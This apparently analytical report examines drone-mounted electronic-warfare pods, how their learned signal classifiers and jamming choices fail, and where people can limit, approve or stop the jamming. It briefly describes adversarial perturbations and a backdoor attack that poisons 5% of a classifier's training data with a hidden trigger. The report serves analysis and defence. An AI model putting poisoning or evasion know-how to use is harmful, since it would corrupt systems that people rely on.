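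The Marines flew the Valkyrie again in October 2024 at Emerald Flag, a large test event in Florida. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Multi-domain test event Emerald Flag provides opportunity for XQ-58A* (2024) identifies this as the drone's fourth test flight for the Marines and emphasises its tactical data link, the radio connection aircraft use to exchange information. According to ASDNews' *Kratos XQ-58A Demos Collaborative EW and Kill Chain Closure* (2024), initial results met the threshold for "autonomously exchanging relevant tactical information". The event also included collaborative electronic warfare, but that threshold concerns communication. An aircraft can automatically share an emitter's position with others while a person decides what to do about it.

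### The Army's pod for the Gray Eagle

The US Army's Multi-Function Electronic Warfare-Air Large pod (MFEW-AL), built by Lockheed Martin, was designed for the Gray Eagle, a long-endurance propeller drone. In October 2023, the company announced a test at China Lake in which Army electronic warfare soldiers used the pod against a variety of emitters (Lockheed Martin, 2023). It said this was the first time in decades that such soldiers had successfully conducted airborne electronic warfare.

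Lockheed Martin doesn't specify in its announcement which tasks the soldiers did and which the pod did. It credits the soldiers with conducting the electronic warfare, so they probably controlled the jamming, but the pod's software may well have sorted and identified signals before they acted. The pod had flown on a Gray Eagle drone earlier, but in the 2023 test it flew on an MC-12W, a crewed twin-engine aircraft, so the test can't show how well the soldiers could have run the pod over a drone's radio link.

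The Army later dropped the pod. DefenseScoop's *Army moving on from MFEW aerial jammer, embracing backpack as ground-based solution* traces the trouble to requirements the Army fixed more than ten years earlier. Brigadier General Wayne Barker, who oversaw the Army's electronic warfare purchases, said the technology and the threat had changed, but the contract and requirements did not allow for adjustments. The Army had already removed the money for buying the pods from its 2022 budget, but it had kept testing them and had still hoped to equip a first unit in fiscal 2026.

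The pod then lost much of its role in an Army reorganisation, which ended purchases of Gray Eagles and disbanded some of the aviation brigades that would have used it. By then, small, cheap drones could also carry jamming equipment. None of these reasons involved a failure of autonomy, and Barker said the Army still needed airborne jamming. He planned to start with equipment that other services or companies already had and improve it in steps.

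Work on existing Gray Eagles continued after purchases of new ones ended. In October 2025 the drone's manufacturer, General Atomics Aeronautical Systems (GA-ASI), announced a contract to add another electronic warfare capability. GA-ASI (2025) described a common chassis into which engineers can plug equipment from different suppliers. The chassis addresses the inflexibility Barker complained about, but the company did not claim that the new equipment would act by itself.

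A second contract, in April 2026, covered listening equipment. GA-ASI's *U.S. Army Strengthens Gray Eagle® With New ELINT Upgrade* (2026) says the sensor will identify and locate air-defence emitters while the aircraft stays out of range of air-defence weapons. At an Army exercise the year before, a Gray Eagle flew missions to detect, identify, locate and report emitters. The company said the aircraft automated some of its operators' input. When an aircraft reports an emitter to a commander, people still decide whether to jam it.

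### BAE Systems' pod and Helsing's planned aircraft

BAE Systems has shrunk the jamming equipment of large crewed aircraft to a size that drones could carry. In February 2026 the company announced that it had flown the prototype in a weapon pod with the US Air Force (BAE Systems, 2026). The test used a stand-in aircraft "representing" a Group 4 or Group 5 drone, the two heaviest classes in the American system. The company didn't specify whether the aircraft had a crew.

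The pod ran BAE Systems' own jamming software and an application from another supplier. BAE made no claim about autonomy and published no measurements of the jamming. The tests are evidence that the smaller hardware flies and runs its software, but they don't establish who controlled it.

The CA-1 Electronic Attack (CA-1EA) is at a much earlier stage. The German company Helsing (2026) unveiled it in June as an "AI-powered autonomous aircraft" that would jam ground radars to open a safe corridor for the aircraft behind it. At the time, Helsing had not yet flown the strike version on which it is based. According to Aviation Week's *Helsing Targets Electronic Attack Europa CCA For 2031*, the strike version is due to begin flight tests in March 2027, at first with a pilot on board because of airspace restrictions, and an early jamming version is due to follow in 2028. Helsing wants the jammer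 ready for service in 2031.

Its design adds a second generator to power the jammer, because drones are short of electrical power. Another German company, Hensoldt, would supply the jammer, which Helsing expects to work at up to 100 kilometres. Four of the drones would protect two crewed fighters, flying ahead of them because the drones are slower. Each drone would still have 250 kilograms of capacity for short-range missiles against air defences, so it could both jam a radar and fire at it.

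People would remain involved in flying the jamming version, which shares its autonomy software and ground controls with the strike version, the CA-1 Europa. Janes reports that Helsing will supply a command system that operators use to plan, control and watch the Europa's missions. Helsing's Centaur software can fly the aircraft, while another Helsing product, Cirra, handles electronic warfare. It is unclear from the published plans whether Cirra would need an operator's approval before it jams.

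### British and Turkish jammers

In July 2020, according to Janes, the manufacturer Leonardo and the Royal Air Force (RAF) flew a group of small drones against radars that simulated enemy air defences. Each drone carried a modified BriteCloud, a decoy that jams radars. Valpolini (2020), in *Leonardo Electronic Warfare capability at the heart of Royal Air Force*, calls the drones "remotely-piloted", so people controlled their flight at least in part. DefenseMirror's *Leonardo RAF Demo Massive Electronic Attack Using Drone Swarms* adds that the decoys "were programmed and navigated to work collaboratively". The decoys could have done this by following a timetable set before take-off, without any communication or decisions in flight.

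StormShroud, a jamming drone, entered RAF service in May 2025. It combines the small Tekever AR3 aircraft with Leonardo's BriteStorm jammer and is meant to protect crewed jets. The British government's defence laboratory, Dstl, helped develop it, and the RAF presents it as a step towards using autonomous systems in front-line operations. However, Airforce Technology reports that a human unit, 216 Squadron, flies the drone with support from the RAF Regiment, the service's ground force.

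BriteStorm is the clearest case in which software chooses the technique. Shephard Media's *StormShroud enters service with UK RAF to suppress enemy air defences* says that BriteStorm detects and evaluates threats, then chooses the most relevant countermeasure. Leonardo credits its electronic warfare experts with the techniques. A lookup table can make such a choice, so the description doesn't show that BriteStorm learns.

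Turkish drones carry a family of pods called ANTIDOT, made by the electronics company ASELSAN. In January 2025 the drone manufacturer Baykar released a video of a flight test on its Bayraktar TB2 drone. The Aviationist (2025) identified the pod in the video as ANTIDOT 2-U/S, the listening pod. It identifies and locates air-defence radars and immediately sends the data to the ground control station, according to Polygon Journal's *ASELSAN Launches Electronic Warfare Pods at SAHA EXPO*. Operators can therefore see what the pod has found, but this doesn't establish that they must approve a response.

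The larger jamming pod weighs 45 kilograms, about a sixth as much as the ALQ-131 carried by crewed fighters, and draws 1,100 watts. European Security & Defence (2024) calls it "fully autonomous" but also says it uses "loaded" techniques, meaning ones that people prepared beforehand. The pod may therefore work automatically without any machine learning, as the American receiver of 1958 did.

Turkish forces have used the pods outside the laboratory. Army Recognition (2025) reported in October 2025 that the large Akinci drone was flying with a listening pod and a jamming pod together. According to TurDef's *ASELSAN’s UAV EW Pods Demonstrated in Naval Warfare Scenario*, ASELSAN claims in its report on its 2025 activities that the two kinds of pod successfully jammed a ship's radar during a naval exercise. TurDef also reports the company's claim that the jamming pod is operational in Türkiye and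 abroad, but notes that "abroad" may not mean an export. The naval exercise is evidence of jamming with equipment made for drones, but the division of work between the pods and their operators is unknown.

### Chinese drones and language models

A Chinese air force video that Wei described in the *South China Morning Post* shows the GJ-11 stealth drone flying ahead of a J-20 fighter and a J-16D, a crewed electronic warfare aircraft. The formation fits a plan to send the drone closer to the target, but the video does not show the drone jamming by itself, and the J-16D may do all the jamming.

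In a paper, Chinese defence-industry scientists describe a large language model, the type of software behind ChatGPT, that they developed to command a drone that attacks radars and communications. According to Chen, also in the *South China Morning Post*, test results suggest that it made better decisions than reinforcement learning and experienced human experts. The result concerns decision-making, not the jamming of a real radar in flight.

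In January 2026, DroneXL (2026) reported on a Chinese state television broadcast about a swarm of 200 drones under one operator. The operator specified the desired effect, and the drones could divide reconnaissance, decoy and strike roles among themselves. This would count as software tasking other aircraft, but the test concerned the swarm's resistance to jamming rather than its use of jamming. According to CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), an American study of Chinese writings from 2019 to 2024, China had largely lagged behind the leading military powers in research on autonomous swarms and intended to catch up. Newer Chinese work could have narrowed the gap, and China may keep its jamming tests secret.

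### Missing test data

L3Harris, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems do not give the number of test runs in their announcements. One success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single test, but only about one chance in a thousand of passing ten independent tests in a row. A company could also make twenty attempts and truthfully announce the best one as a success.

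The three companies also leave out error rates. A useful report would give both the share of threats the software missed and the share of harmless signals it labeled as threats. Either figure alone can mislead, since software that labels every signal a threat misses no threats.

The choice of emitters is almost as important. Lockheed Martin mentions "a variety of threat emitters" without listing them, and L3Harris mentions "unknown threats" without explaining what was unknown. The aircraft may have had a description of the radar but not its position, or the radar may have been missing from the threat library. Only the second case would have tested cognitive electronic warfare.

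The companies don't identify who had the authority to transmit, apart from Lockheed Martin's reference to soldiers. In the Army experiment that L3Harris announced in April, an operator may have approved every transmission, approved a list of emitters before take-off, or only watched while the software jammed, and the drones would have looked the same from the outside in each case.

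## How learned classifiers and jamming choices go wrong

Laboratory studies give some idea of the error rates that manufacturers leave out of their announcements. Most of these studies use communication signals or ordinary radios because radar recordings are scarce. They are therefore better evidence of how a pod's classifier could fail than of how often it would. Mislabeling a signal can also affect which jamming technique the software chooses and what it learns from the result.

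### Signals that differ from the training data

Weather weakens signals, hills and buildings add delayed reflections, and every receiver adds its own distortions. A classifier that was trained under other conditions may do much worse in the field, a problem researchers call distribution shift.

In *CorteXforge*, Joly, Cardoso and Gorce (2026) measured how much accuracy a classifier of communication signals loses when it moves from simulated signals to real ones. They trained a network on the RadioML 2018 dataset, which they class as simulated, and tested it on real transmissions of the same 24 modulations between radios in a shielded room. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 23.2%, where random guessing would score about 4%. Less noise raised accuracy above 90% on the simulated signals but brought no clear improvement on the real ones, so noise alone can't explain the drop. A pod in flight would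 also meet movement and outside interference, which the room excluded. However, this network had never trained on a real signal, and engineers would normally include some.

Changing the receiver also causes errors, especially in fingerprinting, the recognition of individual transmitters. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a small variation in receiver hardware can reduce accuracy by about 20%. In *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025), researchers trained networks on one day's signals from two receivers and tested them over the next three days on receivers not used in training. The best method identified 65 to 70% of the transmitters. Results were worse for satellites in *OrbID* (2025), where a network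 classifying whether two signals came from the same satellite was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Comparing each signal with several reference signals raised that to only 54%.

White, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *BladeSEI*, point to one likely cause. If an engineer records one radar on Monday and another on Tuesday, a network can tell them apart by changes in the receiver between the two days. It will then score well on recordings from those days but not on later ones. To let researchers check for this, the team recorded radar-like pulses from 12 radios of the same model and batch. They used four receiver channels on two days and heated the radios on a hot plate for one of the sessions. So far they have published results only for the easiest case, with training and testing on one channel in one session. The best network's F1 score was above 0.98 at a signal-to-noise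 ratio of 25 dB. At 10 dB it fell to 0.71 for one kind of pulse and 0.57 for the other, and at 0 dB the network's performance was close to chance.

Some wartime signals will be missing from every training set. In Popular Science's *BAE Systems Wants To Defeat Jammers With Thinking Machines*, Joshua Niedzwiecki of BAE Systems explains that even a radar with well-known peacetime signals can have a "war reserve" mode, a waveform its owner has kept back. Engineers can't measure in advance how much a classifier's accuracy would fall on a signal their side has never recorded.

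### Confident labels for unknown emitters

Most fingerprinting networks, like other classifiers with a fixed list of classes, give an unfamiliar device the closest known label, according to *HyDRA* (2025). *C²T-OpenMax* (2026) adds that confidence scores can stay high for such devices.

In *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Shebert, Martone and Buehrer (2021) tested a network on simulated mobile-phone, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals. It labelled 94.5% of the known types correctly when the signal was stronger than the noise. They then gave it five signal types that were not in its training data. It identified none of them as unknown, because it had no way to do so. High accuracy on known signals therefore does not show how a classifier will handle unknown ones.

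A new receiver makes the two kinds of error harder to balance. In *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that a new receiver lowers the confidence scores of known devices, and that the usual adjustments for it can then give unknown devices high scores. Raising the threshold makes the software reject more known devices, while lowering it makes the software accept more unknown ones.

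### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms when hostile emitters are rare. Suppose a pod picks up 10,000 emitters, of which 10 are hostile, and its classifier detects 99% of the hostile ones but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are right. Jamming on every alarm could harm civilians who depend on the jammed signals.

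The percentage of alarms that are right depends as much on the share of nearby emitters that are hostile as on the classifier. Among 100 emitters with 10 hostile ones, the same software would raise about 10 true alarms and one false one, so 92% of its alarms would be right. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless signals, 99% would be right. A manufacturer could truthfully quote 99% for a pod whose alarms would be wrong nine times in ten over a busy coast.

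More evidence can reduce the false alarms, as this table shows for the case with 10,000 emitters.

| Condition for an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Two looks agree, and their errors are independent | 9.8 | 1.0 | 91% |
| Two looks agree, but half of the false alarms recur every time | 9.8 | 50 | 16% |
| One look, and the location rules out 90% of the false alarms | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |

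Measuring a signal a second time helps a great deal if a burst of noise caused the first error, but it doesn't help if the classifier has mistaken a harmless type of radar for a hostile one, because it will make the same mistake on the next pulse. Measurements from different places along the flight path are better than measurements in quick succession, because the reflections and the overlap with other signals change as the aircraft moves.

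Location helps identify a radar because it doesn't depend on the waveform. A signal from a civil airport's radar mast is probably harmless even if it resembles a missile radar's. But a crew can park a mobile missile battery beside a civil radar, so location alone can't establish whether a signal is a threat.

Direction also helps the pod separate signals that overlap in time and frequency. In *Open Set Wireless Signal Classification*, Shebert, Kirk and Buehrer (2023) simulated a receiver with four antennas, which let it distinguish signals by direction. With a strong signal (20 dB), their network classified two overlapping emitters with 93% accuracy. With three, accuracy dropped to 68%, partly because some emitters were too close together in angle.

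### Decoys, imitation and small changes to a signal

An opponent can deceive a pod without exploiting any weakness in machine learning. If a cheap transmitter sends the same pulses as a missile radar, the classifier will label it as that radar. The label describes the waveform correctly, but the pod then jams a decoy and gives away its own position. White and colleagues point out in *BladeSEI* that a single software-defined transmitter could imitate several radars at once. They suggest that fingerprinting transmitters by their hardware flaws could expose imitations, because those flaws are hard to copy. But fingerprints carry over poorly to new days and receivers, so this is not yet a reliable safeguard.

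A hostile radar can also imitate a harmless one, but it must still perform its own function. For example, a tracking radar that used the long pulse intervals of a search radar would track less accurately.

A third kind of deception exploits the way networks learn. Small, calculated changes to a signal, called adversarial perturbations, can make a network misclassify it even though the signal is almost unchanged. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) reports that, when perturbations had a tenth of the power of the noise, a network recognised only 1.2% of communication signals using 8PSK modulation and 1.9% of those using QPSK, but 86% of those using PAM4. A defence that rejects suspicious signals raised accuracy to 54% for 8PSK and 31% for QPSK. It helped much less when the perturbation was as strong as the noise, with accuracy on QPSK at 2% with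 the defence and zero without it.

Those tests assumed an attacker who knew the classifier's parameters, which an opponent would probably have to steal or recover from a crashed pod. In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) instead calculated the changes on one network and tried them on others whose parameters the attacker didn't know. They attacked the kind of classifier a radar uses to recognise jamming, so the radar was the victim. Across the 72 pairings of nine networks, the attack succeeded 67% of the time on average, but only 43% between the two least compatible families of networks. Some types of jamming also largely resisted it.

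Xing and colleagues simulated timing errors, phase shifts and noise, but did not transmit the signals. In open air, a perturbation would also have to work despite reflections, movement and an unfamiliar receiver's filters. The results are strong evidence that such networks can be made to misclassify stored signals, but much weaker evidence that an opponent could do this to a pod in flight.

An opponent could also corrupt the training data. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) describes tampering with 5% of the training examples to teach a network to give a wrong label whenever a hidden feature was present. The attack worked more than 90% of the time. On normal signals, the network's accuracy stayed within about 2% of an untampered network's, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem. The attacker would need access to the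 training data, so the origin of shared or purchased recordings matters for security.

### Rewards that teach the wrong lesson

A learning system improves whatever its reward measures, which may differ from what its designers want. Popular Science describes software that protects a force's own radio link and measures its success by the bit-error rate, the share of received bits that are wrong. The receiver can measure this rate directly, but it doesn't account for speed. Suppose the link can send 10 megabits per second with 2% errors, which its error-correcting code can repair, or 1 megabit per second with none. Software rewarded only for a low error rate will choose the slower setting and lose nine tenths of the capacity. Engineers can fix this by rewarding the amount of data that arrives intact.

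A jammer's reward is easier to corrupt, because the opponent controls the evidence. Suppose a pod assigns one technique a value of 0.7, which is accurate, and a second a value of 0.5, although the second barely works. The radar's crew can see in their own receiver that the second technique is weak, so they pretend to lose the aircraft whenever the pod tries it. With a learning rate of 0.2, three of these false successes raise the second value from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.68 and then 0.74, so the pod now selects the weaker technique. Once the crew stops pretending, a single failure lowers the value to about 0.6, but a missile may already be in the air by then.

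The radar may be learning as well. Suppose it has two frequencies and the pod can jam only one at a time. The radar uses the first frequency 80% of the time, so the pod's values settle near 0.8 for jamming the first and 0.2 for jamming the second. The radar's software then detects the jamming and moves to the second frequency. Unless the pod happens to try jamming the second frequency, it will fail seven times in a row before its value for the first drops below 0.2 and it switches. The radar can then move back to the first frequency.

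Faster learning doesn't solve this. If the pod always jams the frequency the radar has just used, and the radar always avoids the one the pod has just jammed, they fall into a cycle where the jamming works every second time. The pod would do equally well by tossing a coin. The drone in Grekhov and colleagues' simulation reached a similar result when it learned to hop almost at random. A value learned against one opponent's habits therefore predicts poorly once the opponent adapts.

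### Why testing is hard

Because real radar signals are secret, researchers often have to make their own test sets. *Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization* (2023) uses a set of ten emitters with rising shares of pulse errors. White, Hosford and Ritchie (2026) write in *RadarML* that very few papers on classifying radar signals use experimental recordings, and that results are hard to compare because researchers define the modulations differently. White and colleagues recorded about two million pulses for their own dataset, but they did so in a chamber that absorbs reflections, with one device as both transmitter and receiver.

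Open-air tests are more realistic, but jamming can disrupt other users of the spectrum and lets foreign listeners record the techniques. Armed forces therefore restrict these tests to certain ranges, which have a limited number of emitters. That makes low error rates very hard to prove. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, engineers need about 3,000 independent tests on harmless signals without a false alarm, and repeated pulses from the same radar don't count as independent tests. If an update or on-board learning later changes the model, the old results no longer strictly apply.

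Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the loss of accuracy without labelled field data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) covers software that finds targets in a radar's own echoes. It explains why common estimates tend to be too optimistic when conditions change, and proposes comparing the mix of the detector's outputs in the field with the mix of labels in its training data. For a pod, the mix could change just because the aircraft flew into an area with different radars, so a warning from this method would need a second check.

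*Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (2026) tries to predict how much accuracy a radio interference detector will lose once deployed. All its data are synthetic. The researchers stated in advance which results would refute their claims and proposed a test on recordings from Jammertest 2024, an open-air trial with real jamming. The method remains a promising hypothesis until someone runs that test.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

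The most studied remedy is to let the classifier label a signal as unknown. The 2021 network of Shebert and colleagues flagged 95.5% of unknown signals when the researchers required a score of at least 0.9999 to assign a known label, but its accuracy on known signals fell from 94.5% to 86%. A pod with that drop in accuracy would miss some radars in its threat library or respond to them late.

Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, tested classification software on simulated radar pulses and had it leave unlabelled the fifth of signals it was least certain about. On one dataset, the share of correct labels among the remaining signals rose by up to 46% at −20 dB, where the noise is a hundred times as strong as the signal. This gain is probably less useful than it appears, because the researchers set one threshold for all noise levels, so the software could leave far more than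 a fifth of the weakest signals unlabelled. An aircraft whose pod did this would often have to fly closer before the pod could identify a radar.

Yao and colleagues combined refusal with an adjustment for new receivers. When set to accept 90% of known Wi-Fi devices, their software wrongly accepted 4.7% of unknown ones. The adjustment needs a few labelled recordings of the known transmitters, made through the new receiver. The owner of a Wi-Fi network can easily make these, but an air force can't arrange for an enemy's radars to transmit for calibration.

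A classifier's ability to refuse unknown signals can also fail when another part of the processing chain changes. In their 2023 study, Shebert and colleagues added the steps that a real receiver needs to find each signal and filter out its neighbours. Their new network then recognised fewer than 1% of the signals of two unknown types as unknown, and consistently labelled them as transmissions from 5G phones. They solved this by adding hand-written checks for the structure that each published standard requires, such as its synchronisation signals and error-checking codes. When signals were strong, the combined system detected nearly all the unknown ones. A pod could use such checks to confirm that a signal is 5G and leave it alone, but they wouldn't identify a secret radar, which follows no published standard.

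Engineers can also protect against labelling errors by limiting what the pod may do. If they block the transmitter from a band of frequencies, a labelling error can't make the pod jam in that band. This claim rests on reasoning rather than experiments, and it holds only if the limit works independently of the classifier. A rule such as "jam only hostile radars" offers no protection when the classifier decides which radars are hostile. Even with an independent limit, the pod can still jam the wrong emitter inside a permitted band.

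Engineers can also replay recorded signals into old and new versions of the software and compare the results. The best evidence for replay comes from Joly and colleagues, whose recordings exposed a failure that had not appeared in the simulated test. Replay can test how well a pod identifies signals, but not how well it chooses a jamming technique, because a recorded radar doesn't react to jamming. Testing that choice requires a simulated or real radar that responds.

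When replay reveals a weakness, engineers can retrain the model on recordings from the new conditions. Joly and colleagues found that a network first trained on simulated signals adapted to real ones at least as well as a network with no earlier training, and the advantage was clearest when real recordings were few. In *Sub-6 GHz Over-the-Air AMC via Curriculum Fine-Tuned CNN-Transformers*, Safak, Demirel and colleagues (2026) retrained a network for a new frequency and new antennas, after which it recognised 32 modulations with 91.8 to 93.7% accuracy. The antennas were at most 75 centimetres apart, and each test used the same link as the training. The network did slightly better with badly aimed antennas, but it had received more training by then, so the researchers drew no conclusion about aim.

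Engineers have to test a retrained model on old signals as well as new ones. Rabie and colleagues lock the parameters that the network uses for earlier signals, which reduces the risk that later training will make it worse at classifying them. Locking doesn't protect against problems in the equipment that feeds the classifier. The failure that Shebert and colleagues reported appeared after they added realistic detection and filtering, so engineers need to retest the whole chain, from the receiver to the final label, even when an update leaves the classifier unchanged.

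## Where people can set limits, approve or stop the jamming

People can shape a pod's jamming from its design until after the aircraft lands. Designers have months to make decisions, but they don't know which signals the pod will encounter. An operator during a mission knows far more about the situation but may have only seconds to decide, and can choose only among the techniques already on board.

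| Point of control | What the person knows | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Design and training | Recorded signals and test results, but not the mission | Anything the pod is able to do |
| Limits for a mission | The area, the expected radars and friendly plans, but not what will actually transmit | Permitted targets, techniques, frequencies, power, places and times |
| Approval to transmit | The pod's label for the signal, its confidence score and reports from elsewhere | Whether to jam, for how long and with which loaded technique |
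| Supervision in flight | Whatever the pod and other units report | The technique, the limits and the aircraft's route |
| Stop command | That something may be wrong | Whether the jamming continues, but not the harm it has already done |
| Review after landing | The full recording, if the aircraft returns | Software and limits for the next flight |

*Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2020) contains the American armed forces' shared doctrine for using the radio spectrum and attacking an opponent's use of it. The doctrine is official advice, so a commander may depart from it.

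### Design and training

Engineers decide which techniques the pod can transmit and which need human approval. They can also build in frequency limits that work independently of the classifier, such as a filter that blocks 121.5 megahertz, the international emergency frequency for aircraft.

The people who load the pod for a particular region can narrow its choices further, a step the Joint Chiefs of Staff call geographic tailoring. They usually remove threats from the pod's memory, which shortens processing and leaves fewer ambiguous identifications. Removing threats can also change a classifier's confidence scores. In the earlier example, raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 gave the first radar a confidence of 0.84. If analysts remove the second radar because they believe it isn't in the region, the first radar's confidence rises to 0.95 for the same signal and passes a threshold of 0.9. The increase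 comes entirely from the analysts' belief, so it is unjustified if the opponent has moved the second radar into the region.

When a known radar's signal changes, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want analysts to find out why before anyone responds. The radar may have a new capability or a fault, or the receiver may have distorted the signal while recording it. If the software needs to change, a support unit alters the pod's lookup tables, threat libraries or signal-sorting routines.

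This procedure doesn't fit on-board learning, because the pod would have no analyst to tell a new radar mode from a faulty transmitter.

### Limits for one mission

The commander of a joint force, which combines several services, gives one office authority to coordinate use of the electromagnetic spectrum. This is usually the operations staff, and in large regional commands the director of a spectrum cell normally holds the authority. Units ask the cell for permission to transmit, and its staff merge the requests into one plan, which the units carry out with considerable freedom. Units that jam must also follow the rules of engagement and the control procedures for electronic attack. In multinational forces, this work falls to an electromagnetic warfare coordination cell, a name NATO also uses.

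The spectrum staff can restrict transmissions by place, time, frequency, power and waveform. Their main tool is the joint restricted frequency list, which labels frequencies as "taboo", "protected" or "guarded". Friendly forces must never deliberately jam a taboo frequency, such as one for international distress calls. Protected frequencies carry friendly signals during a particular operation and are off limits for a set period. Guarded frequencies are enemy frequencies that friendly forces are monitoring for intelligence. Before anyone jams one, the commander weighs the military gain against the intelligence that would be lost.

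Even a perfect classifier couldn't replace the guarded category, because a pod could correctly identify a hostile radar, jam it effectively and still cut off a source of intelligence.

The list applies to any jammer, whatever software chooses the technique, because the pod only has to compare frequencies. But it must check the whole band it will jam, not just the target's frequency. For example, jamming a radar at 9,100 megahertz with noise across 9,000–9,500 megahertz would also cover the 9,300–9,500 band that many ships' navigation radars use.

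An area limit can be similarly misleading if it applies only to the aircraft's position. From 6,000 metres, the pod has a line of sight to sea-level receivers about 320 kilometres away. It could therefore disturb radios in a neighbouring country without leaving a box 50 kilometres wide, unless planners also limit its power and antenna direction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that commanders and operators may be criminally or financially liable for unauthorised spectrum use in a host country.

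The frequency list has exceptions. The coordinating authority may lift a restriction if the benefit of jamming outweighs the immediate value of the frequency to friendly forces, and the self-protection of friendly forces has priority over all controls. The appendix doesn't specify whether self-protection covers an aircraft without a crew. If engineers programmed the self-protection exception into a drone's pod, a false missile warning could make it jam a distress frequency. The exception would then depend on the same classifier whose errors the list was supposed to contain. It is easier to justify when crewed aircraft rely on the drone's jamming. If only the drone is at risk, the worst outcome of refusing the exception is losing the drone.

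### Approval to transmit

If a radar sends a pulse every millisecond and a person needs two seconds to approve a response, the radar sends 2,000 pulses before the first approval. A person therefore can't approve the response to every pulse, but can approve jamming a type of target in a given area for a given period and leave the software to respond to each pulse.

A person might approve noise jamming against one type of search radar, between 2,900 and 3,100 megahertz, inside an area of 40 by 60 kilometres, from 02:10 to 02:30, if the classifier's confidence is at least 0.95. That one decision covers 20 minutes, during which each radar sends 1.2 million pulses. The approval needs an area limit as well as a time limit, because a drone flying at 80 metres per second covers 96 kilometres in 20 minutes. A classifier error can make the pod jam the wrong type of radar despite the confidence threshold,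 but the limits on frequency, place and time still apply.

The time available for approval depends on the radar. The Fan Song radar's faster pulses once gave American crews 30 to 40 seconds of warning. That would leave time for a two-second approval, even over a geostationary satellite, which adds about half a second for the request and reply. If the first clear sign comes only after launch, a missile averaging 800 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in 25 seconds.

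Approving a strike can take longer. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that a partner country's AI system has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. Even this procedure would take longer than the Fan Song's entire warning. A force that wants legal advice on jamming a missile radar therefore has to get it before the radar appears, while the force is setting the conditions for approval.

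### Whether people catch the software's mistakes

Human approval reduces errors only if the person has the time and information to refuse. In the earlier case of 10,000 emitters, a classifier raised about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones. If an operator approves 90% of the true alarms and rejects 90% of the false ones, the pod jams about 9 hostile emitters and 10 harmless ones. The operator prevents the jamming of about 90 harmless emitters, but about half of the emitters jammed are still harmless. The 110 decisions take less than four minutes at two seconds each, but two and three-quarter hours at 90 seconds each.

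An operator who sees only the label and the confidence score is unlikely to reject 90% of the false alarms, because every false alarm has passed the same threshold as the real detections. A map of civil radars or a bearing from another aircraft would help more, provided the classifier hadn't already used it.

Reports about Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza suggest that people under pressure may do little checking. An article in The Cove discusses a 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on six unnamed intelligence officers and linked a system called Lavender to lists of targets. Israeli personnel reportedly approved its recommendations after 20 seconds and treated them as equal to human analysis. The Israeli military rejected the investigation's figures and said Lavender was a database that helped human analysts cross-reference intelligence. The article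 also discusses an analysis for the think tank RUSI by Peter Layton, who argues that such systems encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, and action bias, the tendency to prefer acting to waiting.

Outsiders can't calculate an error rate for human approval from disputed accounts of one campaign, because they don't know how many recommendations were wrong. The accounts also concern lethal strikes rather than jamming. Operators might check jamming less carefully because they can't see the harm from a ground station. But complaints about interference could reveal a mistake within minutes and make operators more careful next time.

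Researchers could test how well jamming operators catch a classifier's errors by having them work through replayed missions, some with the classifier's labels and some without, and planting wrong labels among the right ones. If they rejected all 30 planted errors, researchers could be 95% confident that the operators would miss fewer than one such error in ten. The planted errors would have to be rare, because people who expect a mistake every minute probably check more carefully than people who haven't seen one for weeks. At one error per two-hour session, 30 errors would take 60 hours of testing.

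The Cove proposes a spoken check for strikes. The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and any warning about the origin of its data, and the commander acknowledges each item before deciding. Above a set level of risk, a second person would also have to agree. The author offers both procedures for units to try but gives no test results. For jamming, they would suit decisions made before take-off, such as whether the pod may use a guarded frequency. Reading the score aloud might slow a careless approval, but it wouldn't give the commander independent evidence about the signal.

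### Supervision in flight and the order to stop

Under human supervision, the pod transmits without waiting for approval, and the person sees mainly what the pod reports. Sending every pulse record would require a link of about 15 megabits per second in surroundings as busy as the Turing dataset's all-band recordings. A pod with a slower link can send only a summary, such as the radar's name, the confidence score and the technique in use. If the classifier has mistaken a harmless radar for a hostile one, the summary will contain the same error.

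Other units can provide the missing information. In the system the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe, spectrum users report harmful interference, and the spectrum staff check whether operations follow the plan and coordinate changes. This system helps a supervisor only if the staff can quickly trace the interference to one aircraft.

Armed forces have a standard order for ending electronic attack, "CEASE BUZZER", defined in *JP 3-13.1*, the American electronic warfare doctrine that the 2020 publication replaced. With an unmanned aircraft, the person who hears the order has to send the pod a command to stop. Suppose a ship reports interference after 30 seconds, the staff need 20 seconds to find the responsible aircraft, the operator reacts in 2 seconds, and the command takes a quarter of a second to arrive by satellite. The jamming lasts about 52 seconds, and a faster link would shorten it by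 at most a quarter of a second. A live display of which pods are transmitting, and on which frequencies, could save much more time.

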